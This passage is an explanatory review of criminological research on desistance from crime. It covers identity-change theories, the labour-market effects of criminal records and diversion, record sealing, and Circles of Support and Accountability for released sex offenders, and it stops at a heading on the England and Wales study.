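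Binnall would replace blanket bans with conditions that fit the individual, and he cites research that praises Canada for doing this. A Canadian officer might forbid a woman contact with drug dealers because she committed her past crimes with them. But nine in ten women in one sample had much the same order, which makes it doubtful that anyone tailored it to them. The order's wording was narrower than in Massachusetts, covering people involved in crime rather than everyone with a record, but officers often applied it even to people whose offences were long past.

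A few officers used their discretion the other way. One woman had started a relationship with someone she met in prison, and said she would rather return to prison than end it. Her officer took legal advice and allowed the relationship, provided the partner came to supervised visits and showed proof of treatment for substance abuse. The officer thought the couple might support each other but might also lead each other back to drugs, which seems true of many such relationships.

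Wang, who wants to abolish the bans, reports that many officers in Iowa and part of Kansas told researchers they didn't enforce them. Comparing states with and without a ban might therefore show little difference even if strict enforcement would have an effect. New York dropped its ban in 2021, which offers a possible natural experiment. But the same law limited the use of prison for other parole violations, so researchers would have to separate the effects of the two changes.

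## Identity change and personal agency

Turning-point theory explains desistance mainly by what happens to a person, such as meeting a wife or finding steady work. But two people can get the same chance and only one may take it. Several criminologists therefore put more weight on whether offenders come to see themselves differently and on personal agency, meaning people's capacity to choose a different life and act on that choice. In studies, people whose view of themselves improves tend to offend less. However, few of these studies can show that the new view came first, and friends and family still matter after researchers account for identity.

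### Hooks for change

Giordano, Cernkovich and Rudolph (2002), in *Gender, Crime, and Desistance*, studied a more recent group than the Glueck men, half of it female. In 1982 they interviewed all 127 girls in Ohio's only state institution for delinquent girls and 127 boys from three similar institutions. In 1995 they reinterviewed 85 per cent of those presumed alive, who were then about 29. They also recorded the life stories of 97 women and 83 men.

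Neither attachment to a spouse nor a stable job clearly predicted who had stopped offending. One reason may be that few people had either. Only about a quarter were married, compared with 66 per cent of the Glueck men at a similar age, and 8 per cent had a reasonably happy marriage, a stable job and an income above the poverty line. About half of that group had stopped offending, compared with 17 per cent of those who had neither a spouse nor a full-time job, which gives Sampson and Laub some support. But the group with neither was large, so that 17 per cent amounted to about 14 people, and a theory of marriage and work can't explain how they stopped.

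Giordano and colleagues looked for an explanation in the life stories. They proposed that desistance involves four cognitive transformations, or changes in how a person thinks. For Frank, the invented burglar, these might be:

1. He becomes open to change in general.
2. He comes across a "hook for change", such as a job or a girlfriend, and sees it as both valuable and incompatible with burglary.
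3. He starts to imagine and build a "replacement self", perhaps as a reliable father.
4. Burglary stops appealing to him.

They usually expect openness to come first and make Frank notice the hook. The hook then helps him form a new self, which gradually makes crime less attractive. In Sampson and Laub's theory, by contrast, Frank may want to steal as much as ever, but his wife and his boss restrain him. If he loses both, only a new self would still hold him back.

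Participants raised identity and agency without being asked, so the researchers are less likely to have suggested these ideas to them. However, Giordano and colleagues built the theory from these interviews, so the same interviews can't test it. The theory is also very flexible. If Frank marries and keeps stealing, one can always say that he wasn't open to change or that the marriage didn't mean enough to him. A fair test would measure his openness before he meets a partner.

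### Redemption and condemnation

Maruna was less interested in the events that lead people to stop offending than in how they make sense of their lives. *The Liverpool Desistance Study and probation practice* (Maruna, Porter and Carvalho, 2004) describes how he began collecting life stories from former prisoners in Liverpool in the mid-1990s. He found participants by asking those he met to introduce him to others. The study compared people who had been going straight for at least a year with people who admitted they were still committing crimes and had no immediate plans to stop. The two groups had similar backgrounds. Most participants were about 30, had left school at 16 and had spent around three years in prison.

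The active offenders tended to describe themselves as doomed. A 33-year-old heroin dealer said he would be an addict "to the day I die". In his 2001 book *Making Good*, Maruna called this kind of story a condemnation script. The two groups differed most when asked what they expected their lives to be like in five or ten years. The question made little sense to many of the active offenders, and a surprising number said one of their goals was to win the lottery.

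The people going straight told life stories that Maruna called redemption scripts. They admitted their crimes but said the person who committed them was not "the real me", who had been decent all along. They also found a use for their past, often by warning young people not to repeat it. Many described going straight as rebellion against a system that expected them to return to prison. This let them stop offending while still seeing themselves as rebels.

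Active offenders' talk of poverty, stigma and criminal friends struck Maruna and colleagues as fairly level-headed, whereas people going straight seemed to rely on "positive illusions". The researchers suggest that active offenders may not be thinking irrationally or need to correct their thinking. Counsellors often insist that offenders take full responsibility for their crimes, but on this view the excuse "that wasn't the real me" may be harmless or even helpful.

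The study can't show that redemption scripts help people stop, because Maruna compared the two groups at one point in time. Those going straight had already stopped for at least a year, so stopping may have shaped the stories they told. Men with similar criminal records may also have different prospects. A man who says he will never get a decent job may be right, in which case his lack of prospects could explain both his story and his crimes. Two graduate students who knew nothing about the speakers coded parts of the interviews, which reduces the risk that the researchers found only what they expected but doesn't show whether the 
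change in story or the change in behavior came first. Maruna also left out most of the former prisoners he met, who were neither clearly going straight nor clearly committed to crime.

Maruna doesn't think that people can simply adopt a better story. In *Interview of Prof. Shadd Maruna* (Cheliotis and Giannoulis, 2025), he complained that some rehabilitation programmes just tell people to change their narrative, and said that narratives do not change "by fiat". In his view, people first need new experiences that break down the old story, such as a chance to lead or to help someone. This order resembles turning-point theory, but the experience need not be a marriage or a job, and it has to change how people understand their lives as well as what they do all day.

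### The feared self

In *Desistance and the "Feared Self"*, Paternoster and Bushway (2009) argue that a change of identity comes first. In their theory, an offender thinks of himself as someone who commits crimes, and he keeps this "working identity" as long as it seems to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Suppose a burglar named Frank starts to make less money from his burglaries, spends another six months in jail, and his girlfriend leaves him. At first he blames bad luck. Later he decides that these things keep happening because he is a burglar, and he pictures himself at 50, broke and alone. This feared self gives him a reason to change.

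He then begins to want different things. He avoids his old criminal associates and accepts dull work he would once have turned down. Only at this point can a job or a new relationship do much for him, partly because employers and partners want some sign that he is serious. In turning-point theory, a man can settle into marriage and work and give up crime without quite deciding to, which Sampson and Laub call desistance by default, whereas Paternoster and Bushway think people have to decide to stop.

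| Theory | Predicted order of events |
|---|---|
| Sampson and Laub | A job or marriage, then less crime, with or without a new identity |
| Giordano and colleagues | Openness to change, then a hook, then a new self, then a loss of interest in crime |
| Maruna | New experiences, then a new story about the past, which helps the person keep going straight |
| Paternoster and Bushway | Discontent and a feared self, then a decision to change, then help from jobs and relationships |

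Some people describe something like a feared self. Giordano, Longmore and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms Underlying Desistance from Crime*, interviewed a woman called Liz, who partied less because she didn't want to be "that mom", and a man called James, who gave up drugs after his cousin died of a heroin overdose. Several people said a visit from child protection officers had made them change. In these cases an outside event seems to have produced the fear, so the process may be less private than Paternoster and Bushway suggest.

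Na, Paternoster and Bachman (2015), in *Within-Individual Change in Arrests in a Sample of Serious Offenders*, find support for the theory among the Glueck men themselves. One of them, Michael, joined the military because he was afraid of getting mixed up with his old gang again. They take this as evidence that his identity had changed before he enlisted. It could equally mean that he saw himself as the same person but knew how easily his friends influenced him and wanted to get away from them. They also point out that offending in Norway fell before men started stable jobs or married, as the theory predicts, although ageing or courtship could explain some of that fall.

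Natural experiments cast doubt on the idea that a new identity must always come first. Hurricane Katrina forced some released prisoners to move, which seems to have helped them stay out of prison. In Washington State, mothers' arrests began to fall only after conception. A slow build-up of discontent doesn't explain that timing well. Giordano's theory explains it better, because a pregnancy can act as a hook for developing a new identity.

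Paternoster and Bushway could reply that some of the mothers were already discontented and that the pregnancy gave them a reason to act, which is possible. They could also say that people who stop offending without a change of identity have only lost the opportunity and have not really desisted, but then no evidence could count against the theory.

### Which came first?

The most serious objection to all three identity theories is that people may describe themselves differently because their lives have already changed. If Frank stops stealing at 28 only because he is tired, he may still tell an interviewer at 35 that he had decided to become a different man. Giordano and colleagues accepted in 2002 that "change talk" differs from actual change. They noted that a story of reform means less when someone tells it from the basement of a crack house, and they checked the stories against arrest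 records.

In their later research, participants often named their children as the reason they had changed. Yet in a survey at about age 37, 26 per cent of those who had stopped offending were childless, the same share as among those who had not. The parents may still have been right, since a child might change one father and not another. But a researcher who heard only from people who had stopped offending would overestimate how often having children leads people to stop.

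Researchers can partly answer the objection by measuring identity repeatedly over time, so that nobody has to remember how they felt years ago. Na and colleagues used data on 1,044 people with drug problems released from Delaware prisons in the 1990s. Interviewers questioned them up to four times in the five years after release, and the researchers compared each person's better and worse periods. They measured "good identity" with six statements, such as "I feel that I am a failure".

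When a person's score rose by one standard deviation, arrests were 9 per cent lower. After adjustment for work, income, relationships and other changes, the difference shrank to 4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The adjusted analysis also used far fewer observations, which makes a small effect harder to detect. The score's link with drug use was stronger and remained significant. Having a job was associated with 24 per cent fewer arrests, even after adjustment.

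Na and colleagues think the link between identity and arrests may have shrunk because a better identity leads people to find work, and work then keeps them from offending. If so, adjusting for work removes part of the effect of identity. But the link would also shrink if work came first and improved both people's opinion of themselves and their behaviour, as turning-point theory would predict. The analysis can't tell the two apart because it relates changes in identity, work and arrests over the same periods. People may also feel better about themselves because they have stopped using drugs.

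The six statements are a weak measure of identity because they measure self-esteem, and a successful burglar may have high self-esteem. Paternoster and Bushway's theory even implies that an offender should feel like a failure shortly before he begins to change, so a low score could be a good sign. Na and colleagues reasonably argue that people feel better once they believe they are on the right track, but then the measure captures a later stage of the process and misses the feared self that is supposed to start it. Na and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the feared self and describe their support for the theory as partial.

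*Identities through Time* (Rocque, Posick and Paternoster, 2014) also tested the theory, on young people from the general population. It found that offending declined as identity improved, even after adjusting for other influences. However, it used a similar good-or-bad measure of identity, and most of these young people had no serious criminal career to give up.

A study by Thomas LeBel and colleagues, which Na and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring identity before desistance. It followed 130 male property offenders in England for about ten years after their first interviews in the 1990s. Men who had held hopeful attitudes, such as seeing themselves as family men, had fewer problems after release, and those with fewer problems were less likely to reoffend. This result can't come from men rewriting their memories after succeeding. But a man is more likely to see himself as a family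 man if he has a family waiting for him, so his relationships may have shaped his identity before the study began.

Interviews soon after release haven't settled the question either. Tara Opsal talked to 43 women just after they left prison and again about three months later. Jobs and changes in identity both seemed to help them, but Na and colleagues say it was impossible to tell which came first. Alisa Stevens studied people in therapeutic communities at three English prisons. Members of these communities live together and help run them, and Stevens found that they discovered skills they had not known they had and began to imagine a life without crime. This fits Maruna's view that new experiences change the story people tell about themselves, though people who join such communities may already want to change.

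The Delaware prisoners came from a randomised trial of drug treatment, which could help test identity theories. The treated group later had 17 per cent fewer arrests than the control group. If treatment improved people's identities before their behaviour, that would be much better evidence for these theories than a link between identity and behaviour. It would still not be conclusive, because treatment may also reduce drug use in other ways.

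### Wanting to change and managing it

Even if a new identity helps people stop offending, it may not be enough to keep them from starting again. *Desistance from Crime during the Transition to Adulthood* (Copp, Giordano and colleagues, 2020) used five rounds of interviews from the Toledo Adolescent Relationships Study, which has followed 1,321 people since adolescence. Offending fell when people's identities changed, but changes in closeness to parents and in contact with delinquent friends also made a difference after adjusting for identity.

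Copp and colleagues conclude that changes in thinking do not lead to lasting desistance on their own. This goes slightly further than their result supports. If identity and friends both predict offending, each probably has some effect of its own, but some people may still stop without new friends. The result does count against the idea that once offenders decide to stop, everything else follows.

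The 2024 report on the same study compares 310 people who had stopped offending with 76 who had not. Those still offending were more likely to say that others saw them as troublemakers, but the gap was less than half a standard deviation. The difference in friendships was much larger. Seventy-one per cent of those still offending had friends involved in crime, compared with 14 per cent of those who had stopped. Neither difference shows what caused what, since people who still offend are likely to have a reputation for it and to spend time with others who offend.

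Those still offending were more likely to agree that they had got tired of the hassles of crime and had stopped blaming other people for their trouble. These attitudes resemble the openness to change that begins Giordano's sequence. One explanation is that many people become open to change long before they manage it. Another is that people who gave up crime years ago have less reason to be tired of it. Following the same people for several more years would show whether those tired of crime now are the next to stop.

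Seeing oneself as committed to a relationship may not be enough either. People who were more committed to their partners were more likely to have stopped offending, but this link disappeared after adjustment for infidelity and violence between partners. Giordano and colleagues infer that actions matter more than attitudes. However, commitment may make some people faithful and non-violent, in which case adjusting for their behaviour hides the effect of commitment.

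Being known as a good parent, partner or provider did not predict whether someone had stopped offending, which is the result that fits identity theories least well. Being known as angry or as a "partier" did predict continued offending. Losing a bad identity may therefore matter more than gaining a good one, which fits Paternoster and Bushway's emphasis on fear better than the idea of a replacement self. But the survey asked participants how other people would describe them, not how they saw themselves. Some who had stopped may have thought of themselves as good parents but doubted that others did.

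## Criminal records, stigma and recognition by others

A person can give up crime and think of himself as a changed man while employers, landlords and neighbours still treat him as a criminal. In experiments, a criminal record makes employers much less likely to call an applicant back. In Texas, people who narrowly avoided a first felony conviction were about half as likely to be convicted later. Clearing a record years afterwards seems to help much less, at least with finding work.

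### What a label can do

Sampson and Laub use labelling theory to argue that a criminal label can cut someone off from ordinary routes out of crime, such as a job. The label may also change how that person sees himself. If employers keep turning down Frank, the invented burglar, because of his conviction, he may come to share their opinion of him and decide that he will always be a burglar.

The law itself blocks some ways out of crime for people with criminal records. *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (Pager, 2003) notes that in some American states a felony conviction can bar a person from public housing, from voting, and from jobs in health care, child care or the public sector. A record may also affect whom a person marries, as it seems to in Denmark.

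Criminologists often speak of primary desistance (a period without offending), secondary desistance (a change of identity) and tertiary desistance (acceptance by a community), which roughly match Nugent and Schinkel's three terms. For Frank, tertiary desistance might mean that a neighbour leaves him her keys when she goes on holiday. The three may not happen in numerical order, since the neighbour might trust Frank before he trusts himself.

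### Applying for work with a record

Former prisoners are often out of work, but their records may not be the reason, since drug use or unreliability could lead to both prison and unemployment. An audit study avoids this problem by sending trained testers to apply for real jobs and varying what they tell the employer. In 2001 Pager had two pairs of 23-year-old college students, one pair white and the other Black, apply for entry-level jobs in and around Milwaukee. The white pair applied to 150 employers and the Black pair to 200. In each pair, one man said that he had served 18 months in prison for a cocaine felony. The two swapped roles every week so that any difference in charm or appearance would cancel out.

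Pager counted how often employers called back or offered a job on the spot:

| | No record | Record |
|---|---|---|
| White testers | 34% | 17% |
| Black testers | 14% | 5% |

A record halved the white testers' chances of a callback and cut the Black testers' chances by nearly two-thirds. The white testers lost more in percentage points (17 against 9) because they started with better chances. Pager thinks a record probably does more harm to Black applicants, but in the full sample this difference could be due to chance. Race itself clearly mattered, since Black testers with no record did no better than white testers who said they had been to prison.

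Employers seldom looked further into an applicant's past, and only four of the 350 checked a reference. A few preferred former prisoners, including one who thought they worked harder because they didn't want to go back to prison.

Pager's study may understate the barrier to work, because she left out jobs that the law closes to people with felony convictions and ran the study in Wisconsin, which restricts discrimination against people with records. It may overstate the barrier for men who hide their past. It also can't show whether men whom employers reject go back to crime.

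### Avoiding a first felony conviction

Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2021), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, used two natural experiments to test whether a conviction increases reoffending. Courts in Harris County, Texas, can divert defendants from conviction. The defendant usually pleads guilty and serves probation, and the judge dismisses the case if he completes it. An earlier study in Florida had found less reoffending among diverted defendants, but judges may divert those they expect to do well.

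In Harris County, the chance of diversion twice changed almost overnight:

1. On 1 September 1994 a new penal code made prosecutors less willing to offer diversion for minor drug and property felonies. The share of these defendants who received it fell by 24 percentage points.
2. In November 2007 voters unexpectedly refused, by 50.6 to 49.4 per cent, to pay for a larger jail. The courts responded by diverting more low-risk defendants, and the share rose by 18 points.

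The researchers compared first-time felony defendants charged shortly before and after each cutoff date, since people charged in late August 1994, for example, should be much like people charged in early September. They then divided the change in later convictions by the change in diversion, as Galiani and colleagues did with Argentina's draft lottery.

Over ten years, diversion reduced the share of people with a new conviction by about 30 percentage points in the first experiment and 26 in the second, a drop of nearly half in each. Employment rose by 18 and 15 points, although the second increase was not statistically significant. In the 1994 group, the benefits were still growing after 20 years.

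Several results suggest that the record itself matters. Diverted and convicted defendants spent similar amounts of time behind bars, so prison can't explain the difference in their outcomes. Employment grew most in industries that hire few people with felony convictions, such as finance and retail. Diversion also had no detectable effect on repeat offenders, who already had a record.

Doleac suggests another way in which a conviction could increase crime. Someone with a clean record risks losing access to certain jobs if convicted. After a first conviction, that access is already gone, so they have less to fear from a second. This would also explain why diversion made no difference to repeat offenders. The rise in employment suggests that access to jobs matters too, though people may also work more because they are committing less crime.

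A clean record may not account for the whole effect. In the 1994 sample, only about 40 per cent of diverted defendants completed their agreement and kept a clean record. If diversion prevented a new conviction for 30 of every 100 people, and only those 40 benefited, then three-quarters of them would otherwise have been convicted again. About two-thirds of comparable defendants who were not diverted were convicted again, even though people who complete probation are probably less likely to reoffend than average. The defendants affected by the reform may have completed their agreements more often than others, but fear may also have deterred some from reoffending, because anyone who broke the agreement faced punishment for the original offence. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel doubt that fear explains much. Completed agreements lasted less than three years on average, and outright dismissals, which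 carried no such threat, seemed to work equally well.

Convictions can also rise without any change in behaviour. Humphries, van Dijk and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Revolving Door of Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* that prosecutors may be more likely to pursue charges against someone with a recent conviction. But in Harris County the results were similar for jail bookings, which usually follow an arrest. Prosecutors' choices are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although police may also watch known offenders more closely.

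All the defendants in the study were facing their first felony charge, so it is good evidence that a conviction can push someone towards a criminal career, but weaker evidence that a record keeps a man like Frank in one.

### Reminding prisoners who they are

The other part of labelling theory, that people come to see themselves as others see them, is harder to test. Cohn, Maréchal and Noll (2015), in *Bad Boys*, tested one piece of it on 182 men in a maximum security prison in Switzerland. Each man received ten coins worth half a franc and tossed them in private. He could keep every coin he reported as heads, so he could easily cheat without anyone being able to prove it. Beforehand, half the men answered questions about their crimes and imprisonment, such as what they were convicted of. The others answered questions on topics such as how much television they watched.

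Honest men would report about 50 heads in every 100 tosses. The men asked about television reported 60, which means that they lied about roughly 10 of their 50 tails, or 20 per cent. The men reminded of their crimes reported 66, which means that they lied about roughly 16 of their 50 tails, or 32 per cent.

Cohn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 193 men from the general population to check whether any mention of crime makes people cheat. The men memorised a short profile of either a criminal or a non-criminal and answered the questions as if they were that person. The criminal profile did not increase cheating. But pretending to be a criminal doesn't involve recalling one's own shameful acts, so this check can't separate the effect of a criminal identity from the effect of those memories.

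Prisoners who were asked questions that reminded them of their criminal identity cheated on only about half a coin more per man than the other prisoners, and this was measured shortly after the questions. Other experiments with brief reminders have failed to replicate, including one on gender and mathematics that an economist describes in Freakonomics' *Don't Remind Criminals They Are Criminals*. Cohn and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions on people with convictions might increase reoffending by reminding them of their criminal identity. This is possible, but a small increase in cheating over coins in prison is weak evidence for an effect on reoffending.

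### When an old record stops predicting crime

Employers have some reason to care about records, because people who have offended recently are more likely than others to offend again. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, calculated how long this remains true. They used New York records of people whose first adult arrest was in 1980 and followed them for more than 20 years. For each year, they estimated the risk of a new arrest among those who had stayed clean until then:

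risk in a given year = people with a new arrest that year ÷ people with no new arrest before that year

Suppose that police arrest 100 people for robbery at 18 and arrest 60 of them again within seven years. If 4 of the remaining 40 have a new arrest in the eighth year, the risk that year is 10 per cent (4 ÷ 40). In the real data, the risk for people first arrested for robbery at 18 had fallen to 9.6 per cent after 7.7 years, the same as the arrest rate among all New Yorkers of that age. By this measure, they had reached "redemption" shortly before they turned 26.

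The number of years depended on the offence and on age at first arrest:

| First arrest for | At 16 | At 18 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

These periods are probably too short. Some people who seemed to have no new arrests will have been arrested in other states, as Blumstein and Nakamura acknowledge. The rate for the general population is also the number of arrests divided by the number of people, so a man arrested three times in a year counts three times. This overstates the general population's risk, so the risk for people with an old record appears to fall to that level too soon.

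An employer is likely to compare an applicant who has a record with one who has none. People who had never been arrested had a risk of arrest below 3 per cent a year at every age, and the risk for people with a record never fell quite that low. Blumstein and Nakamura therefore asked when the gap would be small enough for an employer to accept. If the employer tolerates an extra risk of 5 percentage points, someone first arrested at 18 needs to go without another arrest for 4.8 years after a property crime or 8 years after a violent one. That is a generous allowance, since the employer would be accepting applicants with more than two and a half times the risk of someone with no arrests.

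Other researchers have reached similar or somewhat longer estimates. *Evaluating the Impact of "Old" Criminal Conviction Decision Guidelines on Subsequent Employment* reports an average of 7 to 10 years across several studies. For someone like Frank, who has been to prison and offended many times, the wait is probably longer than in the New York sample, because few people there went to prison after their first arrest.

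### Hiding the record

If old records are a poor guide to risk, one remedy is to stop employers from seeing them. "Ban the box" rules, named after the tick-box on application forms, bar employers from asking about convictions until late in the hiring process. According to *Second Chance Hiring*, a research summary by the American funder Arnold Ventures, these rules have widened the racial gap in who gets an interview and reduced employment among young Black men with little education. Doleac also concludes that they usually don't work.

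The likely reason is that employers who can't see criminal records guess from what they can see, including race. The Cato Institute cites an estimate that 33 per cent of Black men in the United States have a felony conviction. Suppose 100 Black men, 67 of them without a felony conviction, apply to an employer who wants to avoid anyone with one. If he can't ask about records and rejects all 100, he turns away those 67 too. If the application form asked about convictions, he could identify the 67 and might interview some of them.

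Record sealing goes further by removing a record from public view, so that a background check doesn't reveal it. This could matter a good deal, because 68 per cent of the 806 hiring professionals surveyed by Agan, Garin and colleagues (2025), in *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, said that their firms run such checks. Yet Agan and colleagues found that removing an existing record did not improve people's employment on average. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for sealing, points out in *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records* that the Pennsylvania part of the research covered only cases that had not ended in conviction. It is reasonable to expect sealing those records to help less, but a study of sealed convictions in New Zealand also found no effect on employment.

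After a change in California law, officials in San Joaquin County reduced thousands of old felony convictions to misdemeanours without waiting for people to apply. The order depended partly on the first letter of a person's surname, according to a Cato Institute (2024) brief, so people whose convictions were reduced early should have been similar to those who had to wait. Agan, Garin and Koustas (2024), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, found that people who had probably asked for a reduction did better in the job market afterwards, but those who received one automatically did not. People who apply may be more determined to find a job. The researchers also had a random group told about their reductions, which made no difference, so ignorance of the change doesn't explain why automatic reductions didn't help.

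These findings are surprising because avoiding a conviction helped so much in Harris County. Agan and colleagues think that a record does early damage to a person's career that is hard to undo. If a court seals Frank's record when he is 35, employers will no longer see the burglary, but they will still see that he has hardly worked. The one clear benefit they found fits this explanation. People whose records were removed did more gig work through online platforms, which often check records but not work histories.

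If this is right, the best time to seal a record is soon after the offence, when the person is also most likely to reoffend. Waiting until Blumstein and Nakamura's redemption point is safer for employers, but much of the damage may be permanent by then. Sealing might still help people in ways that studies of employment wouldn't detect, such as renting a home.

### Vouching for people

Another approach is to give employers more information instead of less. Some American courts issue certificates of rehabilitation to people who have stayed out of trouble. In an Ohio audit study described by Arnold Ventures, applicants with a record and a certificate got callbacks almost as often as applicants without a record. Doleac suggests that certificates may reassure employers by shifting some of the legal risk to the courts.

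Official reassurance doesn't always work so well. Pager describes a 1962 experiment in which employers were less willing to consider a man acquitted of assault, even when he had a letter from the judge confirming the acquittal. The Ohio study measured callbacks rather than jobs or reoffending. If certificates became common, employers might become more suspicious of people with records who didn't have a certificate.

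In one experiment, employers were more willing to hire people with criminal records when offered $5,000 of insurance against crimes by the worker. By contrast, Arnold Ventures reports that a federal tax credit for hiring people from disadvantaged groups, including those with felony records, has not been effective. Employers may therefore worry more about theft or violence than about wage costs.

A certificate or an insurance policy may get a former prisoner a job, but it won't make the neighbours trust him. In *Desistance as a Social Movement*, Maruna (2017) argues that stigma is the main obstacle for former prisoners and that they should fight it together, as the civil rights and gay rights movements did. Such a movement could be large, since roughly as many Americans have a criminal record as have a university degree. Organisations led by former prisoners, such as All of Us or None in California,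 already campaign against discrimination.

Campaigners have to be open about their past, however, and could lose work as a result if employers still behave as they did in Milwaukee. Changing the law may also be easier than changing attitudes. Former prisoners helped lead the "ban the box" campaign, and many employers seem to have responded to the resulting laws by becoming more suspicious of young Black men.

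## Circles of Support and Accountability and mentoring

Some people have no law-abiding friends when they leave prison, and neighbours who know their record avoid them. Circles of Support and Accountability try to solve this problem for sex offenders by giving each man a small group of volunteers, who befriend him and watch for signs that he may reoffend. Small studies in Canada and Minnesota found much less reoffending among men with circles, but a far larger study in England and Wales, published in July 2026, found no difference. Mentoring for other offenders is often part of a package of services, and several trials of such packages have found no benefit.

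### How a circle works

In the summer of 1994, a man who had repeatedly molested children left prison for Hamilton, Ontario. Police watched him around the clock and protesters picketed his home. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Professionally-Facilitated Volunteerism in the Community-Based Management* (Wilson, Picheca and Prinzo, 2007) describes how a Mennonite pastor, Harry Nigh, asked a few members of his church to help the man settle in. A colleague did the same for a similar man in Toronto a few months later. A risk scale had put both men's chances of violent reoffending within seven years at 100 per cent, according to *Circles of Support & Accountability* (Wilson, Cortoni and McWhinnie, 2009), but both stopped offending.

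Canada often keeps its most dangerous offenders in prison until the last day of their sentences and then releases them with no supervision. The Mennonites' circles filled this gap, and the federal government funded a pilot project.

The released man, called the core member, chooses whether to join a circle of four to six trained volunteers. In the first two or three months, one of them sees him every day and the whole group meets weekly. The volunteers help him find housing, work and hobbies. An outer circle of professionals, such as police officers and psychologists, advises the volunteers. A circle usually lasts about a year, though at least half of those in Vermont go on longer, according to the NCJA's *Vermont Group Support Program to Reduce Recidivism Shows Promise*.

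The volunteers offer the core member companionship and also watch his behaviour. A former core member in Vermont, quoted in the CSG Justice Center's *Vermont DOC Builds Commitment to Restorative Justice*, said he had never before known such "unconditional support, care, and friendship". In Sampson and Laub's terms this is informal social control, because he now has friends he doesn't want to lose. If a core member starts spending his afternoons near a playground, the volunteers will challenge him and may tell the police.

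Companionship should reduce recorded reoffending. Monitoring may deter a man from offending, but it also makes any offences he commits more likely to be detected, so a circle could increase his chance of arrest even if it makes him less dangerous.

Official monitoring has a mixed record. The blog Conversable Economist quotes a 2018 review by Doleac, which found that having fewer meetings with probation officers did not make people more likely to reoffend. But adding people to a DNA database made them far less likely to reoffend, apparently because they expected to get caught. If that is right, volunteers may deter someone from reoffending when they see him often enough to notice what he is doing.

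Wilson and colleagues deny that monitoring alone explains their results, partly because two of them had seen most core members stay friends with their volunteers for years. A trial could separate the effects of monitoring and friendship by giving some core members volunteers who promised never to report them, but a prison service seems unlikely to agree to that.

### The Canadian comparisons

Two Canadian studies matched core members with other sex offenders whom the authorities had also held to the end of their sentences. The pairs left prison at about the same time, with similar treatment histories and a similar general risk of reoffending. The first study covered the Ontario pilot and the second covered circles across Canada. These are the numbers of men with a new charge or conviction:

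| | Pilot: circle (60 men) | Pilot: no circle (60 men) | National: circle (44 men) | National: no circle (44 men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average follow-up | 4.6 years | 4.4 years | 3.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Sexual offence | 3 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Any violent offence, including sexual | 9 | 21 | 4 | 15 |
| Any offence | 17 | 26 | 5 | 17 |

Sexual reoffending was 70 per cent lower among core members than in the comparison group in the pilot, and 83 per cent lower in the national study. These percentages are based on very few men. In the pilot, 3 core members and 10 men in the comparison group reoffended sexually, and in the national study 1 and 6 did. If circles had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100 in the pilot and about 11 times in 100 in the national study. The results for violence are much less likely to be due to chance.

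The groups were imperfectly matched in both studies, but the differences ran in opposite directions. In the pilot, the core members scored higher on a scale of sexual risk, because the project had sought out the most dangerous men. In the national study, the comparison group scored higher on a different scale. Wilson and colleagues therefore looked separately at 37 men with similar scores whom they could follow for a full three years. Two of the 19 core members reoffended, compared with 12 of the 18 men in the comparison group.

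A selection effect is still possible. A man who lets a group of strangers question him every week may already have decided to stop offending, and the comparison group may have included men who had turned a circle down. Circle managers also helped the researchers find core members for the national study, and the managers may have remembered their successes more readily than their failures.

The pilot also hints at partial change. All three core members who committed new sexual offences committed less serious ones than before. One, who had previously been imprisoned for a violent rape, made an obscene phone call. The comparison group's new offences were as serious as their old ones. Three cases are very few, but a study that only counts reoffenders would miss this kind of change.

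### The Minnesota trial

Minnesota's prison service started its own circles in 2008, and Duwe (2012) tested them in *Can Circles of Support and Accountability (COSA) Work in the United States*. Staff asked eligible prisoners whether they wanted a circle, and Duwe then randomly assigned the willing ones to receive one or not, so the two groups should have been about equally motivated. Each group had 31 men, and the average follow-up was two years.

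| | Circle | No circle |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 12 of 31 | 20 of 31 |
| Rearrested for a sexual offence | 0 of 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Reconvicted | 8 of 31 | 14 of 31 |
| Imprisoned for a new offence | 3 of 31 | 8 of 31 |
| Returned to prison for breaking release rules | 13 of 27 | 17 of 25 |
| Returned to prison for any reason | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |

Men with a circle did better on every measure, but only the difference in rearrests was statistically significant. After adjustment for 11 other variables, two more differences became significant, and the estimated risk of returning to prison for any reason was 84 per cent lower with a circle. That reduction is surprisingly large given that 15 men with a circle returned to prison, compared with 19 without one, and Duwe warns that the sample was small for so many variables.

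The types of offence suggest that the circles helped partly by keeping men organised. Among the arrests Duwe lists that did not lead to prison, core members had 7 for failing to register as a sex offender, against 18 in the control group, and none for driving without a licence, against 6. Each group had 4 arrests for simple assault, and core members had more for theft. A volunteer who reminds a man to send in his registration form may keep him out of prison, but that does not show that he has desisted from crime.

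Duwe also estimated that the programme saved the state $363,211. There would be no saving without two of the control group's arrests, one for a sexual offence and one for false imprisonment, which he valued at $290,000 each.

The final results, in *Can Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) Significantly Reduce Sexual Recidivism* (2018), cover 100 men, 50 in each group, presumably including the first 62. Circles reduced the risk of rearrest for a sexual offence by 88 per cent, and four measures of general reoffending by 49 to 57 per cent. All these results were statistically significant. But the 88 per cent probably depends on a few arrests. For example, rearrests of one core member and eight men in the control group would produce that figure. If two more core members had been rearrested, the reduction would fall to 63 per cent.

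This was the only randomised trial among the 15 studies in a review summarised in the College of Policing's *Circles of support and accountability for sex offenders*. Eleven of the others had no control group. In one of these, only one of 60 British core members had a new conviction for a sex-related crime, but that figure is hard to interpret because the study can't show how many would have had one without a Circle.

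### No difference in England and Wales

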